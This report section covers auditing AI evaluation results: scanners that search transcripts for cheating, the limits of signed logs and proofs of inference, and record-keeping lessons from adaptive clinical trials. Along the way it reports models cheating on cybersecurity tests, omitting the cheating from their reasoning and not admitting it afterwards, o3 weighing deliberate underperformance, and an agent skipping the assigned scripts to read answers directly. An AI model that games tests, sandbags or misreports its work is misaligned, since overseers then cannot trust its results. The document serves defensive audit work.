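CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains how the search worked. Three AI models read each transcript alongside a list of known tricks, the original score and the intended solution. CAISI reported cases in which the models' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10, and people confirmed every successful case. The score and the solution were important because, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewing models struggled to tell from the transcript alone whether the target had succeeded, and they mistook legitimate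 answers for cheating when they lacked the intended solution.

Reviewers can use old transcripts to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the test ran. SWE-bench's developers host logs for the results on its public leaderboard. After users discovered that agents could find future fixes in the code's version history, outsiders checked those logs to see which results this had affected. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that those evaluators had run the test without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. A log should therefore record the network settings.

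Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, in reply to the objection that success by an unexpected route is still success. Crashing a server, for example, is a real attack, but it does not show that the model can exploit the flaw being tested. For an auditor, whether such a success counts depends on how the claim is worded. In the 200-request example, working ransomware counts as a success however the attacker obtained it, unless the attacker wrote the code and the target only repeated it. An auditor would need the full input to see whether that had happened.

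### A common method

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) combines practices from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and four other organisations. The evaluator states the purpose of the analysis, organises the logs, reads some of them and narrows the question to something observable. The evaluator then builds a scanner, checks it against human labels and uses the results. A scanner here is any automated search for a pattern in a log, from a list of phrases to an AI model with a rubric.

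In the guide's worked example, a team looked for refusals in hacking tests. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the team switched to an AI scanner. On 400 labelled transcripts, the scanner had an F1 score of 0.998. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. While checking the results, the team noticed that some models gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable, and it widened its definition of refusal to include this behaviour.

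Refusals are relatively easy to label, and the researcher labelled these alone. For subjective qualities such as harmfulness, the guide calls for several people, who ideally do not see the scanner's verdicts. It also mentions AgentHarm, a test whose error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the target that it was being tested. Researchers discovered this only later, and they needed the text of the error messages to do so.

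An auditor checking an attack success rate should depart from the guide's example in one respect, by keeping incomplete runs in the analysis, because they may contain attempts that the tester did not count. The example removes these runs before the analysis starts, which is reasonable for estimating how often a model refuses.

### Scanner errors and the cost of reading

Scanners do much worse on harder questions. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) tested them on four kinds of fault: leaked answers, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks that a model can pass by guessing. The best single-model F1 score was 0.74, for GPT-5.4 on guessable tasks. The worst was 0.14, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on broken tools, where it caught only 17% of the cases people had identified.

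Some of these errors occurred because the scanners lacked context. In CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, agents have to install software packages themselves, but the scanners reported the missing packages as faults. The human labels are also imperfect. The reviewers could see the scanners' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree, and they may have missed faults in long transcripts.

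Even so, the scanners found real problems. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 was supposed to run three scripts and report the labels on the final plot. Instead, it read the labels in the plotting script and never ran any of the scripts. To confirm this, an auditor needs a record of the contents of the file GPT-5.4 opened.

Other studies also found that people need to check a scanner's output. In the airline test, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones, so a team that trusted it would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), a detector caught 29 of 38 cases in which an agent had copied its answer from a source, and raised two false alarms. CAISI recommends starting with scanners that flag too much, because people can discard a false alarm but will probably never look at a case that the scanner missed.

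Giving a scanner summaries of runs takes less compute than giving it the full record, but may be less useful. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that summaries helped some AI models find faults in one benchmark and made other models worse at it, while full agent programs were more informative on another benchmark. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

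Spot checks rarely catch uncommon faults. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a fault that affects a share v or more of transcripts takes about 3/v transcripts read without finding it. If the reader notices each fault only with probability s, it takes about 3/(s × v). Mohl and colleagues assume that people notice 80% of faults and scanners 50%. To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, people would have to read about 75 transcripts without finding a fault, and a scanner about 120. For a rate of 0.3%, like that of cheating on Cybench, the numbers rise to 1,250 and 2,000. Reading 20 conversations, the sample costed in the previous section, would rule out only faults that affect more than about 17% of conversations.

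With that many transcripts, people cannot read them all. UK AISI paid about £30 to run one scanner over 90 long transcripts. At that price per transcript, scanning all 6,390 would cost about £2,130, but probably less because many were shorter. UK AISI got better results by scanning one message at a time than whole transcripts.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluator with a fixed budget gains more from reading a few logs closely than from additional test runs, and the airline test supports them. Repeating it a hundred times would only have made the 20.8% figure more precise. They also argue that recognising one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than carrying out the task. This holds for refusals, but the results for broken tools show it is not always true.

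### Hidden reasoning

A model's written reasoning can show things that its actions do not. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 considered deliberately doing badly on a test and then answered honestly. Only the reasoning text revealed that o3 had considered this, because its final answer would have been the same otherwise.

An auditor cannot rely on a transcript to include the model's reasoning. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat in some cybersecurity runs. The models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Some models discussed whether an action would be cheating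 and then took it anyway.

When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive anyone, and some may have misunderstood the rules.

A model's reasoning helps an auditor decide where to look, but the tool calls and their results are better evidence of what happened. The log should record whether the model produced reasoning for each call and whether the tester could see all of it. Otherwise, an auditor cannot tell whether an empty field means the model wrote no reasoning or the provider withheld it.

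Transcripts also have limits when the people producing the records want to mislead. In a November 2026 Redwood Research study by Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, auditors with extensive research records did little better than chance at spotting deliberate distortion.

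## A signed log that leaves events out

An auditor who reads every transcript provided can still be misled if the tester left some out. Organisations often offer signed, tamper-evident logs as audit trails. These features protect a log's integrity (nobody has altered its entries) but do not establish its completeness (it contains everything within the claim's scope).

### Three entries in a chain

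In a hash chain, the hash (fingerprint) of each entry, called a link, also depends on the link before it:

link_j = Hash(entry_j, link_(j−1))

An appendix to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes how to record a session this way. A server signs an opening entry that fixes the session's identity and start time, and signs the last link when the session closes. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key. The auditor checks both signatures and recomputes every link in between.

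Suppose an attacker makes three attempts on one request, and the target writes working ransomware on the second. The links in the table are shortened and invented.

| Entry | Honest log | Attempt 2 deleted afterwards | Attempt 2 never written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening entry | 5c1e | 5c1e | 5c1e |
| Attempt 1: refusal | a90f | a90f | a90f |
| Attempt 2: ransomware | 27d4 | – | – |
| Attempt 3: refusal | e3b8 | e3b8 | 61fa |
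| Auditor's check | Passes | Fails | Passes |

An auditor can detect that the tester deleted attempt 2 from the finished log, because recomputing the last link from a90f gives 61fa, which does not match the stored e3b8. The same check passes if the scaffold never wrote attempt 2, because the scaffold then computed the last link from a90f and stored 61fa. The scaffold can also number the final refusal as attempt 2, which leaves no gap in the numbering.

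A tester who holds the signing key can also delete an entry later, recompute the links after it and sign the new ending. An outside party can prevent this by keeping a copy of the links as the scaffold produces them, but that copy does not reveal events the scaffold never logged.

*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique from Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamps to Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites. Certificate Transparency arranges its hashes in a tree, which lets someone confirm that one entry belongs to the log without seeing the others. Confirming one entry in a log of 9,700 attempts takes about 14 hashes. A tester could use such a tree to show an auditor one transcript and keep the rest confidential.

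### Twenty-eight falsified runs

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding tool called aider a hash chain over its own log and made it falsify that log in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified every time. A second log, kept outside aider, exposed all 28 falsifications.

The second log came from the sandbox where aider ran. A proxy recorded every request to the model and every reply, and another process recorded each program that started and each file that changed. The team then compared the two logs. Entries found only in the sandbox log were omissions by the scaffold, and entries found only in the scaffold's log were fabrications or rewrites.

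That test was easy because the team knew what was false. For a harder one, the team fixed the comparison rules first, did 84 new runs with three scaffolds, and changed one item in each of 66 copied records. The comparison found 64 of the 66 changes. On the 84 unaltered records, it reported no fabrications but did report omissions, which were real. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, rejects a reply if the model asks for several tools at once, and it records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, 19 of its 28 records lacked tool calls the model had made. An attack scaffold with the same fault would undercount attempts even if the tester was honest.

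The falsified records were hard to spot by reading. Given 115 altered records and their originals, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The team also reviewed 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

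Dai and colleagues assume that the scaffold's log may have been falsified but that whoever runs the sandbox is honest. In an audit of an evaluation, the tester usually runs both the scaffold and the sandbox and could edit both logs. The team partly addressed this by retrieving the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy matched the outside log byte for byte. This may be the study's most useful result for evaluation auditors, although it covers only one provider.

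A provider's copy can still contain false results. In another experiment, software changed the output of a failed test to a pass before it reached the model or the scaffold's log, so the log of model traffic contained the false result. The sandbox had separately recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate success or failure, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. When the target runs real code, an auditor needs independent records of both the model's output and what the code did.

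### Two histories with the same log

Zhao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an auditor can never establish from the audited party's records alone that every action met a policy. Their proof compares two possible histories. In an attack test, the first could be 50 attempts on a request, all of which the target refuses. The second could be the same 50 attempts followed by a 51st that succeeds, which the tester leaves out of the log.

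The two logs are identical, including their signatures, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that is never wrong must return "undecidable". Giving the log's hashes to an outside party doesn't help, because the hashes are identical too.

The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. It also assumes that an independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party cannot change that record. Finally, the auditor's rule must never give a wrong verdict.

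Some of these assumptions fit evaluations badly. A researcher promoting a new attack has a reason to invent successes, so an auditor should look for invented entries as well as missing ones. Another team in the same firm counts as independent in the proof, a weaker standard than the one Brundage and colleagues set. Real auditors also accept some risk of error. A log from a tester with a good reputation and little to gain is still evidence, though it cannot rule out the second history.

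Checking a signed log against a second record may not show whether the log is complete. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. It is impossible to tell from these records whether the agent sent the fourth, because a person may have used the same account. The gateway would also have no record of any email sent by another route.

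### Matching transcripts with the provider's records

The same difficulty arises if the tester uses one API account for several projects, because extra calls could belong to any of them. The tester should use a separate account for each evaluation and tell the auditor about any other accounts that can reach the target.

Suppose the transcripts of the 200-request test contain 9,700 calls to the target. Some of the records that could confirm this number expose more than others.

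| Second record | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's bill | An unreported full run, which would roughly double the charge for the target | A few missing attempts |
| Daily request counts | An unreported run, and the day it took place | Extra attempts on one request, if they look like retries |
| Provider's or gateway's log, with an ID and time for each call | One missing or invented attempt | Calls through another account or route |
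| The same log, with a hash of each input and output | Altered text | Calls through another account or route |

Comparing the total number of calls in the two logs is a weak check for small omissions. If the tester secretly gave the attacker another 50 attempts on one difficult request, the total would rise by only 0.5%, which nobody would notice if about 1% of calls are ordinary network retries. Matching the call IDs in the two logs would expose the extra attempts.

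The provider can supply hashes instead of text to avoid sending out another copy of the ransomware. The hashes will match only if the tester kept exactly what was sent and received, because one extra space changes a hash. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second record contain only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on who can read it and how long its writer keeps it. The tester and provider should agree on those limits before the test starts. Otherwise, the provider may have deleted the log by the time an auditor asks for it.

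If a developer hosts the model it is testing, integrity checks on its own log do not make that log independent. For example, AWS CloudTrail uses digests to protect the integrity of its logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that relying on them means trusting Amazon, which is a problem if Amazon is a party to a dispute over the logs.

An outside record may still exist if the developer rents its attacker or judge model from another company. Each attempt needs at least one message from the attacker, so the attacker's provider can confirm roughly how many attempts there were. If the developer hosts all three models, it has to create an outside record itself, for instance by sending a hash of every call to an outside body as the test runs.

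### Registering the protocol

A complete list of calls does not show which of several runs the tester originally meant to report. A tester can commit to that choice by registering the protocol before the test, as researchers do for clinical trials.

Before the test, the tester puts the request list, model versions, judge prompt, attempt budget, stopping rule and choice of reported run into one file. The tester publishes only the file's hash, so the harmful requests stay secret. After the test, the auditor receives the file, recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The file should include a long random number, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short protocol and check each guess against the hash. A public timestamping service can confirm the date.

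Dai and colleagues committed their comparison rules, with hashes, before the 84 runs and recorded later changes as dated entries. They also registered predictions for their experiments and reported those that failed. For the later experiments, 45 of the 59 predictions held as written.

A published hash leaves two ways to cheat. A tester could register ten protocols and reveal only the one with the best result. A public register that lists every hash under the tester's name would expose this, because the nine unopened entries would remain visible. A tester could also run the test before registering the protocol and present the run as new. The auditor should therefore ask for the provider's log from some weeks before the registration date as well as for the period of the test.

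### Recording inside secure hardware

A tester can also reduce the need for trust by running the scaffold in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program even from the machine's owner. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that includes a hash of the program. An auditor who has read the program's code can then tell that it wrote the log. If the code records every attempt before sending it, the tester can't quietly omit one.

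*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audit evidence by who could have altered it without detection. The lowest grade, 0, is an AI agent's own account of what it did. Grade 1 covers logs that the agent cannot alter but its provider can. Grade 2 evidence resists changes made after an outside witness has received the log's hash. Only grade 3 evidence also resists fabrication before that point, and it requires attested hardware or cryptographic proof of the model's output.

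Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that even grade 3 evidence may cover less than a reader expects. They cite a provider of verification tools that recorded hashes of the content at 3,413 public addresses. For 74 of them, its software stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it was set to accept. Each hash was correct for the part the software had read, and secure hardware could have attested to it. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the record's writer excluded and why. For an attack test, the records would state whether each session ended normally, which request list it used, and which runs the tester discarded and why.

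A tester could also run the attested scaffold ten times and hand over only one log. The scaffold can prevent this by notifying an outside register each time it starts and waiting for a signed receipt before making any attempts.

Secure hardware is available now, but its protection is limited. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia's declared protection for its H100 GPU does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, which matters if the tester owns the machine. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that users must trust the chipmaker's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain GPUs, not on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Attesting the scaffold also doesn't establish which model answered if the target runs on someone else's servers.

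### Proving which model answered

A provider can prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching such proofs to evaluation results. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the weights. It then supplies with each answer a proof that anyone can check against the commitment.

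Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents the prototype FlashProve. It came out on 2 November, and Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second on one H100. Constantin also reports that Anthropic expects outside evaluators to use the method to confirm that a company serves the model they tested.

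With FlashProve, committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, once per model, and covers roughly 16 million requests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). The table compares FlashProve with another November 2026 system, which Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
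| Proving time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads | 19 seconds on one CPU core |
| Part of the reply checked | One token by default | Whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
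| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The proving time and storage are manageable for a small evaluation. If each of the 9,700 attempts fits into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve would need about 25 hours on one H100, and the proofs would take up 182 gigabytes. Many agent tests and long conversations would need more than 1,024 tokens.

The larger problem for an auditor is that the proof does not cover everything. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than the default, and Solberg notes that it does not check random sampling. It also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. If a reply opened with an apparent refusal before giving the harmful content, as some did in Franco's attacks, a tester could cut it after the refusal and still have a valid proof. Sable checks where the reply stops, but it would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs,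 so it suits open models.

Sable and FlashProve also prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary rounding varies from run to run. Sable's modified model differs from the original on the most likely next token at 13.7% of positions, and FlashProve's differs at 6.8% on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. The tester would therefore have to attack the modified model, and the result might not hold for the model customers use, because a different word early in a reply can turn a refusal into an answer.

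Song avoids this by checking random samples of the original model's computation. But at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be good enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it can't establish whether attempt 31 contained ransomware. *TOPLOC* records fingerprints of a model's internal calculations with much less overhead, but the person checking them needs the model's weights, which an outside auditor of a closed model rarely has.

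Anthropic describes FlashProve as "intermediate progress". Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and the code people run all match. For now, an auditor of a closed model will usually learn more from the provider's call log than from FlashProve.

Even a perfect proof would apply only to the replies that the tester hands over. A tester could attach valid proofs to 9,699 attempts and leave out the one that succeeded. The provider could expose this omission by numbering the replies in each account and signing each number together with its reply, which would take much less work than proofs. A missing number would reveal a missing attempt, and the provider would only have to confirm the last number to show that nothing was cut from the end.

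## How adaptive clinical trials keep and share their records

Drug regulators also have to check tests that change midway. In an adaptive clinical trial, researchers use the results so far to alter the rest of the trial, for example by dropping a treatment that is not working. A regulator later has to decide whether each change followed the plan or someone steered the trial towards a better-looking result. The regulator cannot rerun the trial on the same patients, so the evidence has to come from records.

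ACRP's *FDA Offers Guidance on Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2019) quotes the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) definition of an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial's own patients. The researchers must write the possible changes into the protocol, the trial's master plan, before the trial starts. Even a sensible change does not count if they improvise it during the trial.

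The guidelines and studies below are about medicine. Any lesson drawn from them for AI evaluations is this report's own inference.

### Two decisions in REMAP-CAP

REMAP-CAP is an international platform trial of treatments for severe pneumonia, which means that one standing organisation keeps adding and retiring treatments under a shared protocol. *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* dates its registration to April 2016, and *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care* reports that it has recruited more than 13,000 patients at more than 300 hospitals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers compared four drugs that act on the immune system with a control group that received none of them. *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Derde, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports the final results for 2,274 patients.

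Each hospital chose in advance at least two of the five options, and a central computer program assigned patients among them. The protocol allowed the assignment ratios to shift as results came in and set no maximum number of patients. At planned intervals, statisticians calculated the probability that each option was better than the others. The protocol's statistical appendix set thresholds for these probabilities, called triggers, at which the trial would reach a conclusion. A trigger might be a 99% probability that a drug is better than the control.

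On 19 November 2020, the results met the trigger for declaring tocilizumab superior to the control, and the team closed the control arm. On 9 April 2021, the results met the triggers for declaring tocilizumab and sarilumab equivalent and anakinra inferior, and the team closed the remaining arms. The published report gives the date and trigger for each decision, and a supplement lists the adaptations.

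Doctors knew which drug each of their patients received, but neither they nor the trial's steering committee learned the current assignment ratios or the combined results. Under the trial's protocol, a separate group of statisticians ran the interim analyses and reported to an independent monitoring board.

The final analysis estimated an 84.9% probability that tocilizumab and sarilumab are equivalent. It included outcomes from patients who had not finished their 21 days of follow-up by 9 April, so it cannot show what the statisticians saw when the trigger was met. To check that decision, an auditor would need the data as they stood on the day, the analysis program and the threshold.

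Because one arm closed early, the groups also joined at different times. At entry, 67% of control patients were taking corticosteroids, compared with 82–89% in the three main drug groups, probably because steroids became standard treatment for severe COVID-19 during 2020. Derde and colleagues adjusted for two-week periods to account for such changes, which they could do only because the records gave each patient's date of entry.

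### The rules in late 2026

Good clinical practice is the international standard for running and documenting trials on people. The current version, E6(R3), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies write shared guidelines. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) published its edition as *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). The main part took effect on 23 July 2025. A second annex, which covers remote data collection and the use of ordinary health records, takes effect on 15 January 2027.

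ICH's guideline on adaptive designs, E20, still appears to be a draft. ICH's members endorsed the text for consultation in June 2025, and in September FDA published the US version, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), marked "not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* lists the E6(R3) annex, but not E20, as a final guideline adopted at ICH's June 2026 assembly. After the November assembly, RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reported the adoption of a different guideline, on drug stability.

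Until ICH finalises E20, existing regional guidance remains valid. In the United States, FDA's *Adaptive Design Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biologics Guidance for Industry* (2019) advises companies on how to design adaptive trials and what to submit. FDA's regulation on electronic records, known as Part 11, is binding.

Companies have complained that explaining and justifying an adaptive design under the draft seems to take more work than doing so for a fixed one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). That is probably true, but an adaptive design also gives a sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) more opportunities to influence the result. Another commenter, in EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs*, asked for explicit references to E6(R3) so that the two guidelines' documentation standards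 match.

### Registration, the protocol and its amendments

Before enrolling patients, researchers record a trial in a public register such as ClinicalTrials.gov, listing its treatments, planned size and main outcome. Leading medical journals have required this since 2005. Anyone can then look for trials that never reported results, or compare the outcome in a paper with the one the researchers originally chose. Unlike the published hashes described in the previous section, a register entry is readable from the start.

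To find which rules applied in REMAP-CAP in November 2020, an auditor needs the dated versions of its protocol. The registration number isn't enough, because the trial was registered more than three years before COVID-19. E6(R3) lists as essential records the signed protocol, every later amendment, the ethics committee's approvals, and the log of everyone researchers screened for the trial, including those who never joined. The sponsor must define in advance which patients each analysis will include, and explain any later exclusion of a patient or data point.

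The draft of E20 asks for one set of documents before an adaptive trial and another when the company applies to sell the drug.

| Subject | Before the trial | With the application |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptations | What may change, when the interim analyses will happen, and the expected rule for each decision | What did change, the actual number and dates of the analyses, and the reasons for any deviation |
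| People | Who will analyse the interim results, review them and decide | Minutes of the monitoring committee's open and closed meetings |
| Confidentiality | Who will see interim results by treatment, and where the access records will be | Known breaches of the plan, and the results of any audits |
| Statistics | Methods and, where needed, a report on simulations | Results corrected for the adaptive design, and any notable differences between stages |

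A deviation from the expected rule can be justified. Suppose a trial plans to keep whichever of two doses works better, but the higher dose has an unexpected safety problem. The draft generally recommends statistical methods that remain valid if the committee then chooses the lower dose. An auditor would need the committee's minutes to tell this kind of decision from one that simply favoured the company.

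Reviewers have sometimes accepted much looser plans. *Considerations raised during the regulatory and ethics review of platform clinical trials* found that plans should generally describe interim procedures in detail, including the triggers, the thresholds and the monitoring board's role. However, assessors of RECOVERY, a large British COVID-19 trial, accepted a plan without advance stopping criteria because it allowed more flexibility, and the trial's evidence later supported wider approval of tocilizumab. An auditor who has no rule to check a decision against must rely even more on the recorded reasons for it.

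### Randomisation lists, seeds and simulations

In a conventional trial, researchers can draw up a master randomisation list in advance that gives the treatment for each successive patient. The people recruiting patients do not see this list. E6(R3) says it should generally exist before the trial starts. Researchers also record the treatment each patient was assigned, so an auditor can compare the assignments with the list.

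If the assignment ratios depend on earlier patients' outcomes, nobody can write the full list of assignments in advance. The same is true of an adaptive AI test's inputs. To reconstruct one assignment, an auditor would need the version of the assignment program, the ratios in force at the time, the data that produced those ratios, and the seed or the random numbers drawn. The seed alone would not be enough, because the same random number can select a different treatment once the ratios change.

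Seeds also matter for the simulations sponsors use to plan adaptive trials. Checking accumulating results more than once increases the risk of a false positive. If a drug does nothing, one analysis at the usual 5% significance level wrongly finds an effect 5% of the time. If researchers run five evenly spaced analyses at that level and stop at the first positive one, the risk rises to about 14%. The draft of E20 warns that changing a trial's size in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the final analysis ignores the change.

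For some designs, no simple formula gives the false-positive rate, so statisticians simulate the planned trial many times with patients for whom the drug does not work and count how often the trial wrongly finds that it does. If the true rate is 2.5%, 1,000 simulations estimate it with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, and 100,000 reduce that to about 0.05. The draft gives 100,000 or more as a suitable number for this purpose.

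It asks sponsors to document the random seed and to submit any custom simulation code with comments, instructions and an example of how to run it. The simulation report should include a few individual simulated trials that took different paths, so reviewers can follow the decisions. Before an AI evaluation, testers could similarly run the stopping rule and scoring code on made-up scores from a target that never complies. They would find out how many false successes to expect and would have working code to give the auditor.

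### The committee that sees interim results

If a drug is known to be doing badly, its sponsor may behave differently without meaning to, doctors may recruit healthier patients, and patients may drop out. The draft of E20 therefore recommends showing interim results by treatment only to an independent data monitoring committee and a separate group of statisticians who prepare its reports. Both groups should be outside the sponsor and have no other role in the trial.

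The committee normally tells the sponsor what to change without disclosing the results behind it, but the change itself can reveal a lot about them. In the standard formula for comparing two averages, given earlier for repeated AI runs, the required number of patients is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the expected effect. If the committee puts the interim effect into this formula midway through the trial and raises the target from 400 patients to 625, anyone who knows the rule can calculate that the interim effect was √(400/625), or 80%, of the effect the sponsor had assumed.

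The draft suggests limiting the rule to a few possible sizes, so that each size corresponds to a wide range of results. The sponsor can also put the exact rule in a confidential appendix to the committee's charter, where an auditor can still read it afterwards.

If the sponsor needs some access to interim results, the draft calls for a compelling reason, access for as few people as possible, and a detailed record of who saw which data. Under E6(R3), researchers should also record any accidental or emergency disclosure of a patient's treatment. These records cannot rule out an unrecorded leak, which is probably why the draft also calls for a comparison of patients and results before and after each interim analysis.

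Some trials have another committee that decides whether reported outcomes, such as heart attacks, meet the protocol's definitions. E6(R3) says this committee's members should typically not know which treatment a patient received, even if the patient's doctor does.

### Audit trails and retention periods

The Global Health Training Centre's *ICH GCP R3 Glossary* defines an audit trail as metadata that let someone reconstruct the course of events. Suppose a nurse enters 12 days of organ support for a patient and changes it to 2 the next morning. The trail should record both values, the time of each entry, the nurse's account name and the reason for the change, such as a typing error.

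Part 11 requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails, and a change must not hide the earlier entry. E6(R3) adds that staff should not disable the trail and should alter it only in rare cases, such as when someone has included a patient's personal details by mistake. They then have to log and justify the change. The system should also record new user accounts, changes in permissions, and user access.

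Under the guideline, the sponsor "should not have exclusive control" of the data that hospitals enter, because it could then make changes that nobody would detect. The hospital keeps its own source records, such as medical notes and laboratory reports, and the investigator keeps access to the trial data. In an AI test, the provider's call log could similarly serve as an independent record for detecting omitted events, as long as the tester is not also the provider.

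The sponsor must also keep the programs that produced its published results and restrict editing of the data before the final analysis. If someone changes the data after learning which patients received which treatment, the trial report must mention the change.

E6(R3) leaves the retention period to local law. US regulations require sponsors to keep records for two years after FDA approves the drug. If FDA does not approve it, the two years start when the sponsor stops supplying the drug for research and notifies FDA. The EU requires sponsors and investigators to keep the trial's master file for at least 25 years after the trial ends.

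At the storage price assumed earlier, storing the text of 1,000 long AI conversations for 25 years would cost about $7. The guideline also requires records to remain readable, which could be harder than paying for storage. A tester would need to keep the software that opens the logs, or convert the logs and keep the originals.

### False data in patients' records

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, published a study in 2021 of 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, Carlisle had individual patient data (a spreadsheet with a row for each patient), and for the other 373 only the manuscript with its summary tables. Carlisle looked for signs of false data, such as copied blocks of rows, impossible values and material duplicated from other papers. Carlisle called a trial a "zombie" if its false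 data were extensive enough to make it worthless.

| | With individual patient data | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Judged to contain false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged to be zombie trials | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

The enormous gap is not a fair measure of how much the spreadsheets helped, because the journal did not request them at random. At first it asked for them mainly when editors were suspicious, and from 2019 it asked for them for all trials from certain countries, so the trials with spreadsheets may already have been more likely to contain false data. Carlisle was also the only assessor and knew which trials had spreadsheets. No independent investigation established which data were false, and some odd patterns could have innocent explanations, such as copying errors.

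If Carlisle's judgements are right, selection cannot explain everything, because at least 73 of the 526 trials (14%) contained false data. That minimum assumes that the other 373 trials had no false data beyond the six cases found. A reader with only the summary tables would probably have missed many of these, since a copied block of rows is hard to detect from an average.

This supports asking AI testers for every attempt rather than a table of success rates. An auditor could search the attempts for duplicate responses, times out of order, or token counts that do not match the text. These checks would catch careless errors and crude forgeries, but they would be less useful against a tester who had a language model write thousands of different fake refusals. Language models write refusals routinely, so these would be easier to fake than a convincing set of patients, which takes some skill.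 The auditor would still need the provider's log to detect such fakes.

### Checking every entry against its source

For many years, drug companies sent staff to hospitals to compare the trial database with patients' medical notes, often entry by entry, in a process called source data verification. In 2014, Nicole Sheetz and co-authors examined its value for TransCelerate, an association of large drug companies. Across 1,168 trials, people corrected 3.7% of entries after first recording them. Source data verification led to corrections in only 1.1% of entries, while automatic checks and other reviews led to most of the other corrections.

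TransCelerate's members had an interest in showing that they could cut expensive hospital visits. The analysis also could not count errors that nobody found, and staff may have entered data more carefully because they expected a visit. But the analysis is good evidence that checking every entry by hand produces few corrections for the effort.

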